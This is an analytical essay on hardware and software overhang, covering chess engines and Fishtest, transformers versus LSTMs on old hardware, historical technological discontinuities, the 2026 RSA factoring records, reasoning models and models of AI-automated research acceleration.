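MIT FutureTech, the group behind the LSTM experiments, argues that AI's foundational ideas came before the hardware they needed. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text from what came before, and introduced the measure of uncertainty that underlies today's loss. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962. Several people discovered early forms of backpropagation, the standard method for training such networks, before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. In a 1990 review of thirty years of the field, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow serial computers kept neural networks small.

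MIT FutureTech also thinks that faster computers would have led to the missing ideas sooner, because impressive results would have shown which lines of research deserved more work and attracted researchers and money. dynomight describes the same process as a loop. As computing got cheaper, people could try more demanding language models. Some results were promising, so more people joined, and their ideas produced better results and drew more investment.

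In dynomight's account, cheap computing started the loop, but people mainly lacked knowledge of what lay ahead. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, its engineers already understood the physics and could justify a huge investment. In 2000, nobody knew how to improve language models, what a much better one would cost or how good it would be. dynomight imagines a civilization left with only 2005-era technology and a one-sentence message that 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a useful text generator, and thinks its people would build one sooner than we did.

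That thought experiment also supports the opposing view, that computers of the time could have run many of the ideas but people didn't try them. The early discoveries of backpropagation support this view as much as they support MIT FutureTech's, since the idea went largely unused while computers improved. CPLEX's tenfold gain from already published theory and the one-pixel image shifts that would have improved LeCun's 1989 network also support it.

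The experiments with LSTMs suggest how much computing a first test of the transformer would have needed. The transformer's 7.9-fold advantage appeared at about 10^15 FLOP, which the Pentium 4 could have supplied in 12 to 24 days. The matching LSTM would have taken three to six months. At the 40 tokens per parameter used in those experiments, the transformer would have had about 2 million parameters and trained on about 60 million words. One person with a home PC could therefore have shown in 2001 that the transformer was the more efficient design.

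The result might not have impressed anyone. The transformer's loss at that stage was 5.3, including the 1.9 points that no model can remove, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing the next token from 200 (e^5.3) equally likely candidates. It could not have written a sensible paragraph. The person would also have needed the design already, and a researcher looking for it would have had to try many designs that failed. According to the fitted curves, the LSTM would have beaten the transformer in a month-long test on a 486. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same problem for research today, where a method that helps only at scale may look useless in the experiments people have enough computing power to run.

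Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted by Josephson, doubts that this is such a barrier. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer projects can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means something much larger, because leading laboratories run their small experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. A single H100 has about 760 times the rated speed of ASCI Red, though at lower precision. Davidson may be right about current laboratories, but their small experiments would have been far beyond the means of any researcher in 1997.

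### How much testing went into Stockfish?

Chess has an unusually complete record of the computation used to develop its programs. In 2013 the Stockfish project began testing proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of computers lent by volunteers. Each new version plays thousands of games against the current one, and the developers keep the change only if it passes a statistical test. By November 2026 the network had used more than 20,900 years of processor time to play over 10.3 billion games.

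Detecting small improvements takes this many games because chance can hide them. The standard error, about 20 rating points in hippke's 100-game matches, shrinks with the square root of the number of games. After 800 games it is still about 7 points, and many useful changes are worth less than 5. A tester in *more on engine testing* complained that repeated 800-game tests gave inconsistent results. Two runs of 25,000 games each disagreed by more than their stated error.

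Before Fishtest, one developer ran the tests, and progress had to wait for the results. In the 12 months after it started, Stockfish gained 120 points and rose to the top of the major rating lists. Some of that gain came from the new contributors the network attracted. The release notes for Stockfish 17.1 still call reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine".

Comparing Fishtest with what people could afford in 1997 requires converting its processor time to time on an older machine. A reply under *Measuring hardware overhang* lists 14,377,000 positions per second for an eight-core Ryzen 1800, or about 1.8 million per core. The same list gives 5,626 for a 150 MHz Pentium, so one Ryzen core is about 320 times as fast. hammerklavier's faster Pentium results would lower the ratio to between 120 and 145. If Fishtest counts each core separately and a typical volunteer's core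 matches the Ryzen's, its total processor time equals between 2.5 and 6.7 million years on a 150 MHz Pentium.

A volunteer network of the period gives a sense of that number. Wayner (1997), in *Cracked Code Reveals Security Limits*, reported that a group of programmers had broken an encryption code from the security company RSA in 250 days. The following February, their network, distributed.net, broke another in 39 days. McNett (1998), in *The secret message is*, estimated that the network was as powerful as 41,712 Pentiums running at 166 MHz, judging only by code-breaking speed. At that rate, it would have needed roughly 55 to 145 years to match all the computation Fishtest has used. Much of that computation came after November 2016, when Stockfish 8, the version in hippke's experiments, was released (Computer Chess Index, 2026). If Fishtest had run at a constant rate, about a quarter of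 its work would have come before that date, though the true share is probably lower because Fishtest started small. Even a quarter would have taken distributed.net 15 to 40 years.

This assumes that programmers in 1997 would have had to search as many positions as Fishtest does, which makes Stockfish look out of reach. To develop the best engine for a Pentium, they would have needed a similar number of games, but each side would have searched only as deeply as a Pentium can. Because the games are timed, they take about as long on a slow computer as on a fast one. Fishtest's games average about 64 seconds of processor time, and at that pace 41,712 PCs could play 10.3 billion games in six months.

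The games would have been much weaker, but they would have tested the engine at the speeds that mattered to its users. Nobody knows how many of the improvements that Stockfish's developers found with millions of positions per move would have shown up in shallower games. A useful start would have needed far less computing than a giant network running for six months. Linscott reported in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that Fishtest's trial phase played over 400,000 games with at most six computers running at once. At 64 seconds each, that many games would take one PC less than a year.

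The computing power for extensive chess testing therefore existed by 1998, and volunteers were willing to lend it for a cause. But nobody had organized it for chess, and developers may not have known that thousands of quick games would improve an engine so reliably. This is the clearest support for the view that better methods were feasible on the hardware of the time but untried. It applies to programs whose developers can test a change in a minute on one PC, which is not true of large trained networks.

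### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better in principle. Her main example is deep neural networks. Most of the essential methods existed by the 1980s, but ordinary processors did a network's many multiplications largely in sequence. Graphics processors, developed for video games, do many at once, and deep networks became successful when researchers began running them on these chips. Hooker worries that researchers may abandon ideas that suit no existing machine before learning what those ideas can do.

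The transformer fits this account well. During training, it can process all the tokens in a passage at once, while an LSTM must process them one at a time. This makes training much faster on a graphics processor with thousands of arithmetic units, but hardly any faster on a Pentium, which handles only an operation or two at a time. Gundlach and colleagues count operations rather than hours, so their figures leave out this advantage. A factor of 7 to 9 is therefore about the whole benefit on a Pentium 4, but on modern chips the transformer's lead in training time would be larger than its lead in FLOP.

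Hooker's argument implies that modern programs may be the wrong ones to test on old hardware. Stockfish, the transformer and the SAT champion MapleSat19 all beat their rivals on recent machines, but MapleSat19 fell behind older solvers on the Pentium III. The best possible program for a 1995 PC may belong to a family that researchers dropped when faster machines arrived, or that nobody has thought of. Running a modern program on an old machine therefore gives only a lower bound on what the machine could do, and the bound may be less accurate the more the program relies on modern hardware.

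Hooker's argument is difficult to test because researchers have done so little work on the losing methods. If a transformer beats an LSTM today, it could be because it has a better design, suits graphics processors better or has had years of tuning. A fair test would require a serious effort to improve a neglected method on the hardware that suits it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that today's winning methods would have won whatever the hardware, but it doesn't show that a better alternative exists.

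### Latent capability and capability within reach

Some latent capability was also within reach, meaning that people at the time could have produced the better program with the computers, data and knowledge they had.

A 2001 PC could run KataGo's trained network, but the program's strength was out of reach at the time because training the network on that PC would have taken more than half a million years. CPLEX's tenfold gain in 1998 was clearly within reach, since its developers achieved it with the ideas and computers they had, and they could probably have done so some years earlier. Much of the improvement in chess engines was probably within reach too, because testing a small change takes little computing, though it is uncertain how much of Stockfish 8's strength programmers could have achieved by 1997.

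GPT-2 on BlueGene/L is the hardest case, because a fast enough computer and probably enough text existed by about 2005. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have been large at that scale, and smaller experiments could have shown part of it. But the designers would have had to find the transformer and then persuade a nuclear weapons laboratory to give up its main computer for a month or more. Their evidence would have been a model, trained on ordinary PCs, that narrowed the next token down to about 200 candidates.

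## Does large latent capability imply a sudden jump?

When CPLEX 6.5 came out in 1998, its users got a tenfold speedup, mostly from theory that had been in print for years. Some people expect a similar release in AI on a much larger scale. They expect a sudden jump, meaning an advance worth many years of the earlier trend that arrives at once or within a short time. Their argument needs four premises:

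- Hardware that already exists could support far greater capability.
- A few insights, or a fast search for many small ones, would release that capability.
- One project could get the insights before its rivals had even part of them.
- The project could use the new capability at once.

The tests on old machines support the premise about hardware. They can't show that the insights would come quickly or to one project, because installing finished software skips the years that people spent writing it.

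The evidence from old machines is mixed on whether a project could use latent capability at once. Stockfish plays at full strength as soon as it is running, but a better way to train networks gives no benefit until a training run has finished, and a run like KataGo's would have taken far too long on an old PC.

Even the tenfold speedup in CPLEX 6.5 was equal to only a few years of ordinary progress. The versions Bixby tested became 29,000 times faster between 1991 and 2007, or about 1.9 times faster per year. At that rate, a tenfold speedup takes three and a half years, or a little over four if the average excludes version 6.5.

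### Did chess ratings ever jump?

hippke estimated that PCs had slightly more than ten years of latent capability in chess when the gap was widest. If someone had released all of it at once, the ratings of the best programs would show a jump of about ten years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for such a jump in the Swedish rating list, using the top program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It measures a jump by how many years early the advance arrived. For example, suppose a technology improves by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new device reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

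By this measure, chess had no discontinuity of ten years or more. The largest, in 2008, was four years, and part of it came from a hardware change. The testers moved some programs from a 1200 MHz Athlon to a 2.4 GHz Q6600 when a new version of Rybka took the lead. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, and the jump on that list was larger by about the same amount than on lists that had kept their hardware. Rybka therefore did produce a real jump, but one of less than four years.

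The four-year figure is more informative than the absence of a ten-year jump. The latent capability was worth only about ten years in total, so programmers would have had to find nearly all of it in one year to reach the ten-year threshold, and in their best year they found well under half.

Chess also provides a small example of a fast search for many improvements. Stockfish gained 120 points in Fishtest's first 12 months, about two and a half times its average yearly gain from software between 2013 and 2021. This was unusually fast, but well short of a decade of progress in one year. The best available program improved by less than Stockfish did, because Stockfish was catching up with stronger rivals for part of that time.

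The Swedish series ends before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, and it covers chess, which many teams were competing to play well. Progress may be less smooth on problems that fewer people are working on.

### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) applies the same method to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It calls a discontinuity "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

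| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, any size from 10 years | 20 | 16 |
| Robust and at least 100 years | 14 | 12 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had jumps, but AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound because the researchers searched for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. Many of the trends cover centuries, and on average each had 0.001 large robust discontinuities per year, or about a 1% chance in any given decade. That average includes long periods of slow progress and poor records, so the rate in a modern, heavily funded field could be higher.

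A second survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. I think 8% is closer to the right estimate for a technology picked without regard to its history, though both surveys depend heavily on one person's judgment of what counts as a clear break.

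None of the large robust discontinuities in the survey came from an advance in software. AlexNet, the survey's image-recognition case, did not produce a ten-year discontinuity in error rates, but that finding is weak because the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

The causes of the jumps are more informative about overhang than their number. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that produced them, and nuclear weapons fit the overhang argument best. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had discovered fission only a few years earlier, when building a bomb was already worth an enormous effort, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion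 in 2018 dollars on it. Weapons this powerful had always been physically possible, but building them took both an understanding of fission, which came late, and a huge investment.

Other jumps came when a technology passed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' airplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that the fastest ocean liners reached around 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Airplanes improved gradually for 16 years without affecting the record for ocean crossings, because none had the range. When one crossed without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. A gradually rising capability can therefore look like a jump to people who measure only the task it eventually makes possible. Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump that intercontinental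 missiles made in 1957.

The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, sent shells 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building, because it had little use beyond frightening Parisians. If so, the capability was already latent, and the jump happened because what people wanted changed.

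The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows that a sudden jump can be less useful than it looks. In 1858 it carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, while a ship took more than a week. At that rate, a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one came eight years later.

### A chess team with software from the future

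In his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody can date the arrival of human-level AI by comparing computers with the brain, because the amount of computation such AI needs depends on undiscovered methods. A dispute followed over what chess implies about the speed of the transition to human-level AI.

Christiano inferred from his 50-fold estimate that a chess project that came back in time with 20 years of progress could have won the 1995 championship while spending 50 times less on compute than the leader. Hyatt estimated that hardware was then doubling in speed about every year and a half. At that rate, a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, is equivalent to about eight and a half years of hardware progress. Christiano noted that the ratio would be much more extreme in a comparison with Deep Blue.

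This advantage is large but limited, even under the conditions most favorable to a jump, in which the imagined project gets every insight at once and its rivals get none. If that much secret progress is worth less than a decade of hardware, a project with only a year or two of it should have a far smaller lead.

But the result depends on the level of play. A project with software from the future might prefer to use as much computing power as the leader and play far better. In hippke's measurements, Stockfish 8 reaches an Elo rating of about 3205 on a 75 MHz Pentium at three minutes per move. Rebel 6.0 was rated 2415 on a slightly faster Pentium. The 790-point gap is rough because the ratings come from different lists, but by the Elo formula, Stockfish would score 99 points in 100 games against Rebel.

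To close that gap with hardware, the owner of the old program would need about ten doublings at 80 points each, or roughly 1,000 times as much computation. The true factor is probably higher, because each doubling adds fewer points as a program gets stronger. The same software lead is therefore worth a factor of about 50 in computation to a project that wants to match the leader with less hardware, and 1,000 or more to a leader who wants to catch up while still using the old program.

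One participant replied that this nonlinearity makes it hard to know what question to ask, and illustrated the problem with a simple model. Suppose that

rating = log(log(compute)) + t,

where t is time and stands for steady progress in software. If compute grows as e^t, then log(compute) = t, and the rating is log(t) + t. It rises at a rate of

1/t + 1,

where 1/t comes from hardware and 1 from software. At t = 0.5, hardware contributes twice as much as software, at t = 1 they are equal, and at t = 4 hardware contributes a quarter as much. Whether chess progress looks driven by hardware or by software then depends on which years one examines. The model is only a guess at the shape of the curves. It also assumes that new software adds the same number of points on every computer, which rules out adaptation, so it can't settle how much a time traveler's software would be worth on a 1995 machine.

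Another participant drew a different lesson from the same curves, in which a fixed chess program's rating rises slowly as compute grows exponentially. If real-world tasks behave the same way, a rapid fall in the price of computation doesn't prove that hardware is the main cause of progress. The participant conceded that new algorithms do less well on old hardware, which supports Christiano's point about adaptation. A further comment suggested that software could change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude. That might be true, but no effect measured on old computers is close to that large.

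In the discussion of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the critic who thought chess unrepresentative because of its slow, steady progress also said that in some fields a single paper has cut the necessary computation by 20 orders of magnitude. Some problems went from impossible to easy, while others have hardly changed except through faster hardware. The critic argued that anyone using chess as a guide to AI first has to show that AI is near chess on that spectrum.

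Christiano answered that he knew of very few such breakthroughs on problems anyone cared about, and that people had made those few before the problems mattered. He also thought chess had a clean record mainly because its performance measure had stayed the same, while image recognition researchers kept moving to harder tasks.

His answer fits CPLEX reasonably well. Businesses cared a lot about integer programming, and CPLEX's biggest single release was worth about four years of progress. Clause learning fits less well, though its benefits also took several years to arrive. Neither field had a reduction close to 20 orders of magnitude, but researchers chose to study both partly because they had good records, so the critic's point about selection applies to them too.

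### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The contest closed long ago, but people still use the list to measure progress in factoring. *Large-scale computations for PKC* (Thomé, 2024) gives the earlier records, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) covers the two from September 2026.

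| Number | Bits | Date | Time since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | |
| RSA-240 | 795 | November 2019 | almost 10 years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 3 months |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 3, 2026 | 6½ years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 19, 2026 | 16 days |

Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. Both used AI agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors (GPUs) and run it on idle machines. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two primes, so anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them.

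The two records set within 16 days, after six and a half years without a new one, were a smaller jump than their timing suggests. The record rose by 61 bits between December 2009 and February 2020, or about 6 bits a year. At that rate, RSA-260's 33 additional bits would have taken five and a half years, so it came a year later than the trend predicted. RSA-896 then added 34 bits, which would have taken between five and six years at the same rate. Together they put the record between four and five years ahead of the old trend, about the size of the 2008 jump in chess.

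Bursts were also normal before anyone used agents. RSA-250 came three months after RSA-240 and raised the record by 34 bits, as much as RSA-896 did. The record had risen by 27 bits in the previous ten years, so measured against that period alone, RSA-250 would count as a 12-year discontinuity. With so few data points, the measured size of a jump depends mostly on where the trend line starts.

How much of the 2026 progress needed new software depends partly on how much more computation the larger numbers require. Thomé, whose group factored RSA-250, told Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation. If RSA-896 takes three times as much again, it needs about nine times the computation of RSA-250. The standard formula for the method's running time gives a little under seven times.

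Over the same six and a half years, processors would have become about five times faster if their speed kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it did in hippke's comparison of chess hardware. A team running the old software on new machines, as many as the RSA-250 group used, could therefore have factored RSA-260 in less time than RSA-250 took. RSA-896 would have taken somewhat more time or machines. Thomé called RSA-260 "certainly feasible" but "not exactly low-hanging fruit". The long gap before RSA-260 seems to be due mainly to a lack of effort.

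The graphics processors (GPUs) did contribute some software overhang. The method, the number field sieve, first collects many arithmetic relations and then combines them. According to Thomé, collecting them takes the most computation and can be spread over many machines. Data centers full of GPUs were well suited to this stage, but the leading software used ordinary processors. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs wholly on GPUs, and the largest number it had factored was 512 bits long, which took 701 GPU-hours. It uses an older sieve that is slower than the number field sieve on larger numbers.

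One published estimate, apparently for RSA-260, is 4,900 GPU-days, or about $400,000 at market prices. RSA-250 took about 2,900 years of computing on a single processor core, so by Thomé's factor of three, RSA-260 would take about 8,700 core-years. At an assumed one to three cents per core-hour, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. On these figures, moving the work to GPUs cut the cost by a factor of two to six, or less if today's cores are faster than those of 2020.

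According to the same estimate, the machines would otherwise have sat idle, so the run cost almost nothing extra, and this unused capacity is a compute overhang. The 2026 records therefore reflect a modest gain from software, idle chips, and several years in which nobody made a serious attempt.

The agents' main contribution was probably labor. Adapting specialist code to a different kind of processor takes skilled people a long time, and few of them had a reason to do it for a contest that no longer paid a prize. Agents reduced that work enough to make an attempt worthwhile. Like the Paris Gun, factoring RSA-260 was feasible before anyone wanted it enough to do it.

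The 16 days also measure the time between two announcements, not how long the work took. Hall reports that another engineer at Cognition publicly said RSA-260 may have taken seven months. Hall's early report also found conflicting accounts of whether Lu had used AI at all. The records don't show one project pulling far ahead. Two companies succeeded by similar means within weeks of each other, and *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists a third number, the 895-bit RSA-270, that was also factored in 2026. It attributes all three to "faster engineering, not a math break". When many people get the same tools at once, the whole field can advance suddenly without any single project gaining a lasting lead.

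A less publicized result from the same month is a better example of a few insights releasing a lot of capability. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Inria Nancy found a way to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key. *New Technique Bypasses 1,024-Bit RSA Without Factoring It* (McKay, 2026) reports that the computation took 1,380 core-years over five months, compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years for factoring.

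That is a 360- to 720-fold reduction. At the rates of hardware progress in the two chess comparisons, processors would take 13 to 26 years to improve by that much. The computation took less than half as much work as RSA-250, so a university could have afforded it in 2020 if anyone had known the method. Christiano's claim that large breakthroughs come before a problem matters doesn't fit this case well, because people have cared about breaking RSA for decades.

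The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the attack is a huge advance only in forging signatures, which is easier than factoring and doesn't reveal the secret key. The researchers published their method, and others improved on it within weeks. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by early November, the company's agents, working with cryptographers, had further lowered the cost of forging signatures and found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure.

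### The rise with reasoning models

AI models themselves provide a recent candidate for a jump. In 2024 developers began to release reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up around that time. It uses four measures:

- an index that combines many benchmarks,
- the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR,
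- an index of mathematics benchmarks,
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each predicted the following months. On the first three measures, two straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well on any single measure, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

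The one-off rise resembles a sudden jump, while the steeper line is a change in speed. If the steeper line began in late 2024, then by April 2026 reasoning models had made as much progress as the old rate would have produced in three to four and a half years. That put them one and a half to three years ahead of the old trend, not counting the initial rise. Grace describes a similar pattern in superconductors. The material that broke the temperature record in 1987 counts as a 140-year discontinuity, and it also marked an increase in the yearly gain from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins. In both cases, the new approach contributed more by making further progress easier than through its first result.

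It is hard to tell how much of the rise was software overhang, because several things changed within a few months. Models began to write out their reasoning, developers trained them much more heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that turn out to be correct), and users let them use far more computation on each answer. An average response of 20,000 tokens is about 75 times as long as a 200-word answer, and takes at least 75 times as much computation from a model of the same size. At the rates in the two chess comparisons, faster chips alone would have taken 9 to 17 years to provide that increase. Developers could provide it immediately because the chips already existed and customers would pay to use more of them per answer.

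That part of the rise is therefore compute overhang. But older models couldn't have made good use of the extra tokens, so the training that taught newer models to reason was a real improvement in software. The small models that score well with reasoning switched off are also evidence of better software, though they benefited from more training too. Measuring how much of the rise came from software and how much from computation would require comparing models from before and after the change, with equal computation for training and for each answer.

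WeirdML comes closest to holding conditions steady, and it showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such a constrained setting. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

The three measures that did accelerate rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Capability may have risen much less in other areas. As with transatlantic flight, the size of the jump depends on which task is measured.

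The lead didn't stay with one project for long, either. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept its training methods secret. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights, despite having fewer chips.

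## What do the studies imply for the hardware that exists now?

hippke put the software overhang in chess at two to three orders of magnitude and expected it to grow no further. If today's AI chips had the same room for improvement, better software could eventually make each one as useful as 100 to 1,000 are now. But chess is a poor guide to how much room there is. Linear programming gained more, about 3,300-fold, after specialists had thought its software was mature, whereas Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements to LeCun's 1989 digit reader.

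There must be a limit to how much software can improve what a fixed set of chips does, because the chips can run only a finite number of distinct programs. That number is far too large to give a useful estimate of the limit. Li's tests of obscure facts suggest a much nearer limit on how much a network can memorize. The limit for reasoning or research is harder to estimate, so most of the argument is about how fast software is improving now and what could speed it up.

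### What does "sixfold a year" measure?

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, which means software efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. At that rate, a 50-fold reduction, which Christiano found for twenty years of chess, would take a little over two years, and hippke's three orders of magnitude would take less than four.

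The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results ranged from 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models, and other methods in the same paper gave 10-fold and 20-fold. A newsletter article from Epoch AI, written by one of the same researchers, collects the published estimates, with error ranges that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, so each trend line depends on a handful of models. Ho and colleagues also assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. A critic showed that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

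The best estimate in the article is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. A comparison that needs little statistical analysis implies a smaller gain, of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Even if the rate is right, not all of the progress is overhang that could be realized on today's chips. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. The article suggests that much of it came from data, which developers now filter heavily, generate with other models and aim at the tasks they care about. Distillation can have an especially large effect.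 DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. Estimates of software progress usually include the computation used to train the student but not the teacher.

Distillation's share of the measured progress matters for overhang because distillation helps a small model catch up with a larger one that already exists. If a company's best model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce most of its capability with less compute, but it doesn't give the company a way to get a better model from another 10^25 FLOP. Some of the progress also comes from methods like the transformer, which save more compute as training runs grow, and those savings would stop growing on a fixed set of chips.

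More direct evidence appeared in December 2026, when Anthropic published its models' pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set benchmark records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he also thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

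That is a striking claim about existing hardware, but it concerns single training runs. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. MIT FutureTech put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run on current hardware at $105 million. That is roughly 1% of the nearly $10 billion that *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the rest went to serving customers rather than research, but a company with only enough chips for the final run would have little computing power for the other work Kaplan describes.

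The new data also show how much the measured rate of progress depends on the metric. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability indexes have not sped up as much. Conversely, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came from Anthropic's work after pretraining, which takes computation as well as ideas.

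### Could automated research use up the overhang?

People took decades to develop the better chess engines and SAT solvers. AI systems might find equivalent improvements for AI much faster, and each improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects progress to speed up as AI does more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

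The usual model of this feedback centers on the returns to research effort, *r*. Doubling all the research effort ever spent on AI software multiplies its efficiency by 2^*r*, so efficiency doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the doubling before it, and twice as many researchers do the work. The time it takes changes by a factor of

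2^(1/*r*) / 2.

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it nears some limit. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress fades.

This simple model leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests of AI methods need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

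labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If the chips are fixed, doubling the number of researchers speeds up the work by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. The table shows how long ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000-fold) would take under each assumption if the first took 4.6 months, the doubling time at a growth rate of sixfold a year.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Ten doublings if only labor matters | Ten doublings if experiments need compute |
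|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 400 years | about 5,000 years |
| 1 | 3.9 years | 23 years |
| 2 | 15 months | 3.3 years |

The need for experiments raises the threshold for acceleration from 1 to about 1.8. It would rise by less if better software also let each experiment use less compute. That depends on whether small tests can show which methods will work in large models, and for methods like the transformer, small tests show only part of the benefit.

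Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Many assume that software efficiency improves threefold a year, and assuming a tenfold improvement instead would roughly double *r*. But Epoch AI's newsletter article also argues that the estimates credit researchers with savings that came from larger training runs. Its author thinks compute bottlenecks make a runaway acceleration less likely but doesn't rule one out.

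Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks it makes little difference because companies measure progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. A fairer test for fixed hardware would apply the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

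His reasoning is sound for measurements like that, but the difference isn't negligible. Since *r* is a ratio of growth rates, the correction in his example lowers it by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which changes the simple model's result from acceleration to fading. He asks companies to publish the measurements needed to determine the size of the correction.

There is some evidence that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, though outsiders can't check most of it. According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that the company's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below 50% after counting the extra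 computing power Anthropic would have bought to keep its faster researchers busy. By Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling research compute multiplies the pace of progress by 1.9 with no extra labor, a contribution that would disappear on fixed hardware.

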